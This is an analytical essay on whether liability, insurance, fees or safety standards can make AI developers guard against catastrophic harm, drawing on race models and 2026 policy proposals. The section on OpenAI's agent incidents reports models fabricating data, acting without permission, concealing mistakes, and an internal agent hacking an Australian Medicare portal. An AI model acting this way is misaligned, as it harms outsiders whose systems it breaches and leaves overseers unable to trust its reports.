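The studies of oil producers and polluters give good reason to believe that some companies take less care when they can leave others to pay for the damage. They are less useful for predicting how much an AI developer would change its behaviour, because they measure harms that happen often. Departing companies left about 16 unplugged wells a month before the Texas reform and about 3 a month afterwards, a change that a researcher can detect within a few years.

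AI catastrophes would be too rare for researchers to tell quickly whether a change in liability law had reduced them. Suppose ten AI developers each had a 1% chance of causing one every year. If a new law halved that chance, there would be a catastrophe every twenty years on average instead of every ten, and it would probably take more than a century to be confident that the law had worked. Researchers could study smaller incidents instead, but developers may respond differently to liability for those, because they can pay for the damage in full.

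The lack of past losses also makes it harder for insurers to encourage safety as they did in Texas. Typical producers there paid between 1% and 2.5% of the value of the bond each year, while those with weak finances or poor safety records could pay more than 10% to 15%, which gave careless producers a reason to improve. If insurers cannot tell a careful AI developer from a careless one, they will have to charge both the same. Compulsory insurance would then discourage some companies from entering the business, but it would not make the rest more careful.

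The companies in the Texas study were also much smaller than the leading AI developers. A producer needed only about $1 million of annual revenue to be in the largest fifth, which did not respond to the rule. Companies as big as Anthropic or Alphabet might still respond, because a $1 trillion disaster could cost more than even they could pay. Akey and Appel found the strongest effects among subsidiaries of publicly traded companies, so wealth and a public listing do not seem to prevent limited liability from encouraging risk-taking. Still, none of these studies includes a company that could lose more than $1 trillion of market value after a disaster, as Anthropic could.

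Finally, an oil well cannot leave Texas, and the state can claim an insolvent producer's assets ahead of other creditors for some clean-up costs. A computer worm, by contrast, could damage hospitals in fifty countries, and many of those hospitals would struggle to collect anything from a developer whose assets were elsewhere. The developer therefore has less reason to be careful than if all its victims could sue at home. The problem is also harder for any one government to fix, since a developer that dislikes a country's rules may be able to move its riskiest work abroad and keep serving the same customers.

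## Restraints other than liability, and how competition weakens them

A company that harms strangers can lose much more than the damages a court awards. The developer in the trillion-dollar example has $100 billion at stake and skips a $2 billion measure that would halve a 1% chance of disaster. If a disaster also cost it $400 billion in future profits, it would have $500 billion to lose. The measure would then save it $2.5 billion on average, so the developer would pay for it without any change in the law. The argument for mandatory standards depends on the assumption that customers, staff, investors and governments do not threaten developers with losses on that scale.

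### Customers and reputation

If a coding agent deletes a bank's records, other banks will probably hear about it, and the developer may lose their business too. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reviews economic models in which concern for its reputation often makes a company more careful, even when customers cannot judge safety for themselves. But this effect weakens as more companies compete. Competition can also discourage safety research, because the research costs a company the same however few customers it has. In some models, though, companies selling similar products compete for customers by being safer, and may even spend too much on safety.

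These models concern harm to customers. If a criminal used an AI system to attack a hospital, a bank that uses the same system would have little reason to cancel its contract unless the attack suggested that the bank's own agent was unsafe, or the bank did not want the public to associate it with the developer.

The public may also blame AI in general. Suppose a disaster at any one of five developers would cost each of them $100 billion in future profits. Including the $100 billion that the careless developer pays in damages, the industry would lose $600 billion. The safety measure would therefore save the industry $3 billion on average, which is more than it costs. But only $1 billion of that saving would go to the developer that has to buy the measure, so that developer would still skip it.

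If customers would blame the whole industry for a disaster caused by one careless developer, that developer's rivals would have good reason to press it to be more careful. This may partly explain why OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had begun working together on safety by September 2026, as Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*. If customers blamed only the careless developer, its rivals would gain business from the disaster and have less reason to prevent it.

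### Founders, staff and investors

The people who run a developer have a personal reason to be careful if a disaster would hurt them too. This applies to an AI that might kill everyone, but much less to a computer worm that shuts down hospitals. Even a founder who fears for their own life may not slow down if they expect a rival to create the same danger. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) quotes Elon Musk, the head of xAI, who admitted to "dragging my feet" on AI and humanoid robots before concluding that "it's happening whether I do it or not".

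Staff can refuse to do dangerous work, resign or warn the public. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning of the threat AI posed to humanity. Soon afterwards, Musk, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman all said that AI development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The resignation may have influenced them, but so may incidents that summer in which AI agents broke into several organisations' systems. Staff are a weaker restraint when they own shares that will be worth more if the company wins, or when the company can easily replace them.

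Investors' interests depend on what else they own. A pension fund with shares in every large company would lose money on the banks and shipping firms that the worm attacked, so it should want the developer to buy the safety measure. A venture capital fund that owns only start-ups has no such reason. But the pension fund may own too little of the developer to influence it, and probably knows less about the danger than the managers do. ABC News listed the profit motive among the obstacles to a slowdown and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, though OpenAI said it would not sell shares to the public in 2026 while it continued its safety work.

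Companies may also behave well to avoid regulation. This incentive works only if the government would regulate after an accident, so it is a poor argument for promising never to regulate. Like the incentive to protect a shared reputation, it is weakened because new rules would usually apply to every developer, not just the one that caused the accident.

### A simple model of a race

Competition weakens all these restraints if a developer that takes time to be careful loses to one that does not. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI will work without causing a disaster. Each team also has a random capability between 0 and μ. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so a larger μ makes capability matter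 more relative to reducing safety.

A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival wins and its AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, and that all choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and it now takes more risk in those cases, which costs it ε/n. No team wants to change its safety level when the gain equals the cost:

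s = μ/(en)

If this is more than 1, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

| Chance of disaster | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 80% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 60% |
| μ = 2, e = 0.5 | 0% | 20% |

The race is therefore more dangerous when there are more teams, when they care more about who wins, and when cutting corners gives a bigger advantage. Knowing more about capabilities can also add to the danger. If μ is 2 and two teams have an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is zero when neither team knows either capability, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when each knows both. A team that knows it is behind may take risks to catch up, and a leader that knows its rival is close may take risks to stay ahead.

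The model does not include liability, so a team that causes a disaster ends up with nothing, which is no worse than losing the race when e is 1. If that team also had to pay damages equal to the value of the prize, then in the most dangerous case in the table, each team would raise its safety from 0.2 to 0.7, and the chance of disaster would fall from 80% to 30%. Damages worth four times the prize would lead every team to take full precautions. A company whose main asset is the prize could not pay that much, so racing and limited liability make each other worse.

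Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race in which a catastrophe at any company would destroy what all of them hope to win. Three companies get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The common rule that is best for the three together would lengthen this period to 69 months and reduce the chance to about 4%. If only one company slowed to that pace, its rivals would slow only part of the way. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario rather than data, and Gan sets the strength of competition to match the scenario's pace. The model therefore supports the claim that common rules can achieve more than one company's restraint, but it is not good evidence about how dangerous the real race is.

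### When regulating a race helps

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) find in *To regulate or not* that regulation can either improve a race between AI developers or make it worse. In their model, a developer that ignores safety works s times as fast as a safe one, but with probability p it suffers a setback and loses everything it has gained. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. Two developers who reach the goal at the same time share the prize.

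When the prize is large and close, it matters more than the cost of safety or the income earned along the way. If both developers are safe, each gets half of the prize. If both are unsafe, they finish s times as fast but keep their winnings with a probability of only 1 − p. The two of them therefore do better by being safe if s(1 − p) is less than 1, or

p > 1 − 1/s

This does not mean that they will be safe. A safe developer gets half of the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, which adds up to 1/2. An unsafe developer gets s(1 − p) against a safe rival and half as much against an unsafe one, which adds up to 3s(1 − p)/2. Safe behaviour spreads only if it has the higher total:

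p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If ignoring safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers are safe without regulation. Between 33% and 78%, they would be better off if all were safe, but they race unsafely, so regulation helps. Below 33%, they do better by taking the risk, and a rule that stopped them would lower welfare. If the prize is far off, safe developers tend to do well without regulation, and in some cases they are too cautious.

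This result measures welfare as the developers' average payoff, which is its main weakness when applied to harm to strangers. Suppose each setback also causes strangers a loss nine times as large as what the developer would have won. Unsafe development would then be bad for society whenever the chance of a setback exceeded 3.3%, rather than 33%. The developers would behave as before, because they would not bear the extra loss. Regulation would therefore help over almost the whole range in which it is harmful in the original model.

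*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to regulate developers when the regulator may not know how risky a technology is. Developers choose whether to promise to be safe, and only those that break a promise face a penalty, such as being slowed down. The promise takes effect only if both competitors make it, and developers that refuse can take risks without punishment. In the model, this produces better outcomes than punishing every unsafe developer, because it discourages unsafe racing without stopping risks worth taking. The scheme needs real penalties, because otherwise a developer could promise to be safe and then cheat.

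### An experiment with human players

These models assume a lot about how people behave. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice raised a player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum that the experimenters set at 10%, 60% or 90%.

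The experimenters had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. A separate test of participants' attitudes to risk did not predict how they played either. The most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. If AI companies behave similarly, making them pay more for accidents might change little while their rivals are skimping on safety. But the finding about opponents came from an analysis that the experimenters had not planned, and the players risked only their own winnings, not harm to anyone else.

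### What developers have done voluntarily

Developers have nonetheless accepted some restrictions that the law did not require. The largest have published safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they test for and the safeguards they intend to use. But a company can revise its own framework. In April 2025, OpenAI changed its framework to say that it may weaken its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the rival. This policy resembles a strategy in the models by Han and colleagues, in which a developer starts out safe and then copies its rival.

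In April 2026, Anthropic limited who could use the first release of its Claude Mythos model. This probably cost it some sales, at least for a while, so it is evidence that something other than the law can restrain a developer. But the race model also predicts restraint by a leader. When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by e, so it becomes less careful as a rival catches up. A better test would be whether Anthropic restricts a release while a competitor is selling an equally capable model without limits.

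On 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace of development, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei also promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given such access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in November. These arrangements could make reputation a stronger restraint, because customers and the public would hear about dangers that a company might prefer to keep quiet.

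The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists its signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. They later agreed to hire external auditors and form internal safety-monitoring teams by 31 December, and to set minimum internal standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

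Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast companies develop AI. It therefore lacks the feature that makes voluntary promises work in the model by Han and colleagues. In Gan's model, more safety research would not be enough by itself either. If every company had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety research, instead of the assumed 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%.

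Amodei's plan called for common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments. This suggests at least one leading developer does not expect voluntary restraint to be enough. But large companies can benefit from rules that burden smaller rivals, so their support for a particular rule does not show that it is good.

### OpenAI's agent incidents

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour by its models, the first under a new policy of regular disclosure (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The models had fabricated data, acted without permission and tried to conceal mistakes. The company said it did not believe the industry had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI reveals six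 new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*). A month later it had published 19 cases. It rated two of the newest critical, but had taken months to discover or disclose them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

The best-documented case is the breach of an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages released to parliament. On 19 June, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and took public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, it emailed a government inbox for cybersecurity tips from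 the public, and staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

For about the first 54 of the 83 days between the breach and the email, OpenAI may not have known about the breach. Better monitoring might have caught the agent sooner, but it is hard to judge from outside how much that would have cost. For the last 29 days, OpenAI had a record of the breach and had not told the government. It may have needed some of that time to check the facts, but an early warning would have taken very little effort. The last 29 days are therefore better evidence than the first 54 that the company had too little reason to protect outsiders.

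OpenAI did face consequences once the breach became public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised its response, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). The company apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and its chief strategy officer had to answer to Australian lawmakers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). The breach also strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. These penalties were substantial for a breach that seems to have done little direct damage. But they came only after OpenAI reported itself, so they could also lead other developers to look less hard for such incidents or to keep quiet about them.

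It is harder to say whether the incidents happened because OpenAI was careless. Careful companies have accidents too, especially with new technology, and in the trillion-dollar example a developer that buys the safety measure still has a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster. A count of published incidents doesn't show which developer is safest either, because a company that searches billions of runs will find more incidents than a company that does not look. To judge how careful each company was, outsiders would need to know which precautions it had considered and rejected, and what they would have cost. Evaluators with inside access might be able to find out.

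## Proposals to make liability work for catastrophic harm

The Trump administration wants the courts to make AI companies pay for the harm they cause. Evaluators inside a company can report a danger but cannot do this. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. The legal experts in the article doubt that existing law is strong enough.

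Some reformers would make it easier to win a case against a developer. That helps only if the developer can pay, so other reformers would bring in an insurer, the developer's rivals or the government, or would charge the developer before any disaster happens. The developer in the trillion-dollar example has $100 billion at stake and builds the risky product without the safety measure, but it would build the safe product if it had more than $220 billion to lose.

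### Making developers easier to sue

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro, wants courts to treat the training and release of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would make developers strictly liable. In an interview with Filan, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he mainly argues that governments do not know which precautions would make AI safe, while the companies employ most of the people who could find out. A developer that expects to pay for any harm has a reason to look for those precautions, or to wait six months if nobody has found them.

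The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a July 2026 model bill for state legislatures, would impose strict liability by statute for harm that kills at least 100 people, seriously injures 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Victims could collect the full amount from any large developer in the chain that produced the AI model. Businesses that only use the model would not be liable under the bill, and developers could not shift the cost to them by contract.

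These terms would close some of the gaps in existing law. A large developer could no longer escape liability by licensing its model to a start-up that cannot pay. If it published a model for anyone to download, it would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. A parent company would count as a developer if it controlled the AI work day to day, so victims of an xAI model might be able to collect from SpaceX. However, passive investors would stay protected, and the bill does not require developers to hold insurance or minimum assets.

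The main bill in Congress is narrower. Senator Josh Hawley described it at a hearing on 30 September 2026 (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026), and he and Senator Chris Murphy had introduced it by the following evening (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). The bill would amend the main federal law against hacking. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and had failed to install reasonable safeguards, according to 葉 (*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, 2026).

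This is close to a negligence rule, so a developer that installed the safeguards could still build the risky product and owe nothing after a disaster. The criminal penalties are more interesting because bankruptcy would not protect executives from prison. Murphy said executives could go to jail, and evidence from New England's bankers suggests that some managers take fewer risks when they have more to lose personally. But executives could avoid prison by buying reasonable safeguards, so the threat would give them little reason to choose the safe product. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the hearing that hacking laws can also be hard to apply because they may require proof of intent. He urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

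Two other proposals would help victims bring civil claims. Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. According to Targeted News Service, Trahan released it on 7 October 2026 as a discussion draft, which is a step before introducing a bill. An earlier Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would classify AI systems as products and so open them to product liability claims, as Senator Hawley's office explains in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*.

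Changes like these could strongly affect a developer that can pay for the harm but expects to avoid most claims. But they do not change the developer's choice in the trillion-dollar example, where the victims already win their claims and the developer cannot pay them in full.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes making developers pay for disasters that nearly happened. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write a worm that shuts down one hospital, and engineers stop it shortly before it would have spread to thousands. The hospital would recover its loss, and the court would add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, to reflect the much greater harm the developer risked.

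In the interview, Weil imagines a system that would kill a million people with a probability of one in 10,000, and everyone on Earth with a probability of one in a million. American regulators value the prevention of one death at about $10 million. With eight billion people alive, the expected harm is

(1/10,000 × 1 million × $10 million) + (1/1,000,000 × 8 billion × $10 million) = $1 billion + $80 billion

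Nearly all of the $81 billion total comes from the chance of extinction, for which there is the least evidence. The total would be $9 billion if a jury put that chance at one in ten million, and $801 billion if it put the chance at one in 100,000.

Near misses do not happen every time a developer takes a risk, so each award has to be larger than the expected harm. In the trillion-dollar example, the developer would be unable to pay $900 billion of the harm. A 1% chance of that harm makes the expected unpaid amount $9 billion. If the risky product has a 20% chance of causing a near miss, an award of $45 billion would raise the developer's expected payment by that $9 billion. The table repeats the calculation for rarer near misses, ignoring the hospital's own loss and assuming that the safety measure also halves the chance of a near miss.

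| Chance of a near miss | Award needed ($bn) | Award the developer can pay ($bn) | Developer's expected payment ($bn) | Product it builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45 | 45 | 9 | Safe |
| 5% | 180 | 100 | 5 | Safe |
| 1% | 900 | 100 | 1 | Risky, without the measure |

The proposal can therefore work for a developer that could never pay for the disaster itself, but only if near misses are common enough. If the chance of a near miss is below 1.2%, the judgment-proof problem returns on a smaller scale, because no award the developer could pay would be large enough to make it build the safe product.

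Courts would also have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that did not happen. Weil expects each side to bring its own experts and the jury to choose between them, as juries already do for pain and suffering. The jury would ask what risk the people who released the system should have foreseen at the time, using the near miss as one piece of evidence. It would not have to estimate the risk of extinction from AI in general. Individual juries would make mistakes, but Weil argues that this does not matter much if the awards are right on average, because developers respond to what they expect to pay.

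This reply is right only for developers with enough money to pay the highest awards. For other developers, overestimates and underestimates do not cancel out. Suppose the correct award is $80 billion and juries are equally likely to award $10 billion or $150 billion. The average award is correct, but a developer with $100 billion expects to pay only $55 billion, because it cannot pay the larger award in full.

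Another objection is that the developer might prevent the near misses without removing the danger. Suppose that for $0.5 billion it could write a patch that stops every small worm but not the one that would cause the trillion-dollar disaster. It would then avoid all punitive damages and expect to gain $6.5 billion from the risky product, compared with $5.8 billion from the safe one. Society would be worse off than without punitive damages, because the developer would have spent $0.5 billion on hiding the problem.

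Weil would deal with this by having courts award the most when the precautions that would have prevented the small accident would also have made the catastrophe less likely. That would remove the reward for a cosmetic patch. But if cosmetic patches can prevent most small accidents, few cases would qualify for a large award, and the developer would again pay too little for the catastrophic risk. Courts would also need to estimate how each precaution affects the risk of a disaster that has never happened, which is harder than estimating that risk once.

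American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how large they can be relative to the victim's loss. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten times the loss or more would be constitutional. If the hospital lost $100 million, an award of $45 billion would be 450 times its loss. A legislature could change the requirement of malice or recklessness, but it could not change the constitutional limit. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, also worries that developers facing such unpredictable awards might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research.

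### Compulsory insurance

A developer whose assets are much smaller than the harm it could cause will not buy insurance voluntarily, since most of the premium would pay for other people's losses. A legislature could require it to buy insurance, but whether this makes the developer more careful depends on what the insurer can observe about its precautions.

In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) gives the example of someone with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, this person gains $100 by cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. If they must buy $500,000 of cover and the insurer can see how careful they are, the same precaution saves them $500 in premiums. If the insurer cannot see it, the premium stays the same and the person may become less careful than before, because the insurer now pays for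 losses they would have paid for themselves and the premium has left them with less money to lose.

The alternative, requiring a minimum level of assets, does not reduce anyone's care, but it keeps out people whose activity would have been worthwhile. A law that barred every AI developer with less than $220 billion in assets would stop the developer in the example from building the risky product, but also from building the safe one.

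Suppose the legislature instead requires $200 billion of cover, on top of the $100 billion the developer already has at stake. A fair premium for this cover is $2 billion for the risky product, $1 billion if the developer buys the measure, and nothing for the safe product. The table shows the developer's expected gain under different ways of setting the premium.

| Developer's expected gain ($bn) | Risky product without the measure | Risky product with the measure | Safe product |
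|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | **7** | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| Premium matches the risk | 5 | 4.5 | **5.8** |
| Flat $2bn premium for either product | **5** | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| $2bn premium for the risky product only | 5 | 3.5 | **5.8** |

A premium that matches the risk leads the developer to build the safe product. A flat premium makes every option less profitable by the same amount, so the developer still builds the risky product without the measure. The last row is encouraging for insurance because the insurer needs to know much less. An insurer that can tell an autonomous agent from an assistant that waits for approval can correct the product choice even if it does not know how carefully the developer tested either one.

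The main doubt about insuring AI is whether insurers can tell which AI companies are riskier than others. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, drawing on the record of cyber insurance, argue that insurers will struggle to do so. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* accepts that this will be hard, but argues that insurers can still charge more for easily checked features such as the scale of a company's operations. They can also refuse to cover a developer that lacks a particular safeguard, as cyber insurers do with customers that let staff log in with only a password.

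The same paper points out that cyber insurers have coped well with large attacks. In 2017 the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion of insured losses, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32% of their premiums in claims that year. This is good evidence that insurers can stay solvent when they cover a new and uncertain risk, but weak evidence that they make their customers safer. An insurer can stay solvent by charging everyone too much, and the paper treats paying out less than 40% of premiums as a possible sign of overpricing.

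The larger difficulty is that no insurer sells $200 billion of cover. In the example, a developer would have to carry at least $120 billion of cover for the insurance to change its choice, several times as much as any company could buy today. A law requiring that much would in effect ban the risky product, and the safe one too if it applied to both.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes a much smaller requirement. A few leading developers would each have to buy at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, including the failure of critical infrastructure, which insurers usually exclude. They could not use a captive insurer, which is one they own, because no outsider would then be checking their work. Ordinary insurers would probably offer no more than about $500 million, so the government would encourage developers to set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers.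 If the developers did not, the government would threaten to make the insurance industry form a joint pool.

Competing insurers have little reason to pay for safety research, because a rival can wait until the research has made a customer safer and then offer that customer a lower price. A single specialised insurer would keep more of the benefit, and could borrow engineers from the developers as nuclear insurers have borrowed them from power companies. The paper contrasts this with a broad requirement for many companies to buy around $100 million of cover for everyday AI accidents. Such a requirement would mostly give insurers new business, and would not cover the catastrophes for which developers' incentives are worst.

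The premium for $2 billion of cover would do little by itself to deter the developer in the example, which gains $1.2 billion by choosing the risky product over the safe one. Even at 10% of the sum insured, about the most that insurers said they would charge for smaller policies, the premium would be $200 million. So the scheme would have to work mainly through the insurer's inspections and conditions.

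It is unclear how demanding those conditions would be. An insurer that can lose only $2 billion, like a company with only $2 billion, gains nothing from a precaution that cuts the damage from $1 trillion to $500 billion. A mutual also belongs to the developers, who would be voting to impose costs on themselves. Mutuals have a good record in other industries, but AI developers have less of their own property at risk than nuclear operators do. The best reply is that people may respond less to extra liability once the sum is already large. Inspections backed by $2 billion could then achieve much of what inspections backed by $200 billion would, though nobody has tested this for AI.

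The liability rule also affects whether a single insurer covering the whole industry would want higher safety standards. Under negligence, courts tend to compare a company with the rest of its industry, so the insurer could reduce its payouts by keeping the common standard low. Under strict liability, the insurer pays for harm regardless of the standard, so it has more reason to raise the standard.

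### Making rivals pay

In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman proposes shared residual liability, a source of money that does not depend on insurers. If a disaster cost more than the responsible developer could pay, the other leading developers would have to cover the rest between them. Friedman models this on the state associations that pay policyholders when an insurance company fails.

This proposal would raise more money for victims, though not always enough. Five developers with $100 billion each could together pay half of a $1 trillion loss. Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

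The effect on safety is less direct. A developer that causes the disaster still loses only its own $100 billion, so its own calculation does not change, but its rivals now have a reason to care what it builds. Suppose all five developers build the risky product without the measure. Each expects to gain $7 billion from its own product and lose about $4 billion paying for disasters at the other four, which leaves $3 billion. If they all built the safe product, each would gain $5.8 billion, so they would have a strong reason to agree to build it.

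Each developer would also gain $1.2 billion by breaking the agreement while the others kept it, so the developers would need a way to inspect one another and punish cheats. Friedman suggests that they might form a mutual, as many large American law firms have done despite competing fiercely for clients. That could work if membership were essential and the mutual could expel a reckless member. But AI developers guard their technical secrets from one another, and competition law may not allow rivals to agree on which products to sell.

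Friedman would set each developer's share of the bill by its riskiness, using a formula with inputs such as computing power and revenue from AI. These are easy to measure but are poor indicators of how careful a company is. A cautious developer with a large business could owe more than a reckless one with a small business. A single disaster could also bankrupt the whole industry. A government that could let one developer fail might feel it had to rescue five, and if the developers expected this, they would have less reason to watch one another.

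### Charging for the risk in advance

A fee that a developer pays before taking the risk avoids the judgment-proof problem, because the developer still has the money to pay it. Trout's 2024 paper proposes a compulsory government scheme based on such a fee. Developers would pay each time they trained a model above a certain size, and the government would pay for damage that private insurers could not cover.

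If the fee equalled the expected harm that the developer could not pay for, it would be $9 billion for the risky product in the example, $4.5 billion with the safety measure and nothing for the safe product. The developer would then expect the same gain from each option as society does, and would build the safe product without needing a lawsuit or near miss to prompt it.

The scheme needs an estimate of the risk, and Trout doubts that a government agency could learn enough by itself to make one. The scheme would survey experts, including the developers' own, and pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that rewards answers that are more common than the respondents predicted. For example, if 40% of experts say that a system has more than a 1% chance of causing a disaster, but on average they expected only 25% to say so, everyone who gave that answer earns a bonus. People tend to think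 that others share their view, so under certain assumptions an honest answer gives them the best chance of a bonus.

Developers would want to understate the risk of their own models to lower their fees. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee, and fining developers that collude. Even if this worked, the method would reward honesty rather than accuracy. If most experts shared a mistaken view of a danger, they would be paid for reporting it sincerely, and there would be no past disaster to show that they were wrong.

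The basis for the fee also matters. Trout recommends a fee based on the computing power used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the methods. If the risky and safe products needed the same amount of computing, a fee based on that alone would be the same for both, and the developer would still build the risky product, as with the flat insurance premium. Trout criticises the fees that the government once charged nuclear operators because they depended on a reactor's power output and gave its owner no reason to run it more safely. The fees would need to reflect what each model can do and how the developer protects it, and setting them would require nearly the same knowledge that a regulator would need to write a safety standard.

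Catastrophe bonds are another way to set money aside. Investors receive a high rate of interest, but if a specified disaster happens, they lose their money and it goes towards the damage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that Google's parent company, Alphabet, has used them for earthquake risk. A law could require AI developers to issue them, which would draw on pension funds and other investors with far more money than insurers have. If investors demanded $1.2 billion more in interest for a risky product than for a safe one, the developer in the example would have no reason to prefer the risky one.

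Earthquakes suit catastrophe bonds because scientists can measure them within minutes. After an AI disaster, investors might spend years disputing whether a particular model had caused it. Investors also know how often large earthquakes happen, but would have to guess how often AI disasters do. They would probably demand a very high rate of interest or refuse to buy. A single developer would also need $120 billion, which is more than the whole market for these bonds, worth tens of billions of dollars.

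### Harms that no later payment can reach

In the interview with Filan, Weil explains that American damages for a death are usually lower than the $10 million at which regulators value a life, partly because they leave out what the person's life was worth to that person. Even outside a catastrophe, a developer that paid every judgment in full would therefore still pay too little for the deaths it caused.

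Some harms produce no lawsuit. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) gives the example of AI systems that spread misinformation or interfere with elections. Another example is a developer that publishes details of how it trained a model, which helps slower rivals catch up and so pushes the leading companies to hurry. The damage might be serious, but no court would trace a later accident back to that publication. Liability also gives companies little reason to do safety research that their rivals could use for free, so Weil proposes funding such research with prizes and subsidies.

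Governments are often immune from lawsuits, and officials who were sued would not pay damages with their own money. If a government took over a leading AI laboratory, or used a dangerous system itself, the threat of damages would do little to influence its decisions. Victims would also struggle to collect from foreign developers unless treaties required courts in the developers' countries to enforce the judgments.

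Human extinction would leave nobody to bring a lawsuit, and a lesser catastrophe could destroy the courts or kill the potential plaintiffs. Courts could use punitive damages to account for these risks only in cases over smaller accidents that came first. Weil, who wants liability to be the centrepiece of AI governance, accepts that it would not work for catastrophes without such warnings. A developer that expected no earlier accidents would not expect to pay damages, so the government would have to influence it before the model was trained or released, by charging for the risk or setting conditions that the developer must meet.

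## When safety standards do better than liability

A government that sets conditions before release has to judge which precautions are worth their cost, whereas strict liability leaves that judgement to the developer. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identifies four factors that determine which approach suits an activity: who knows more about its risks, whether the people responsible could pay for the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and how much each approach costs to administer.

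### Who knows, who pays and what it costs

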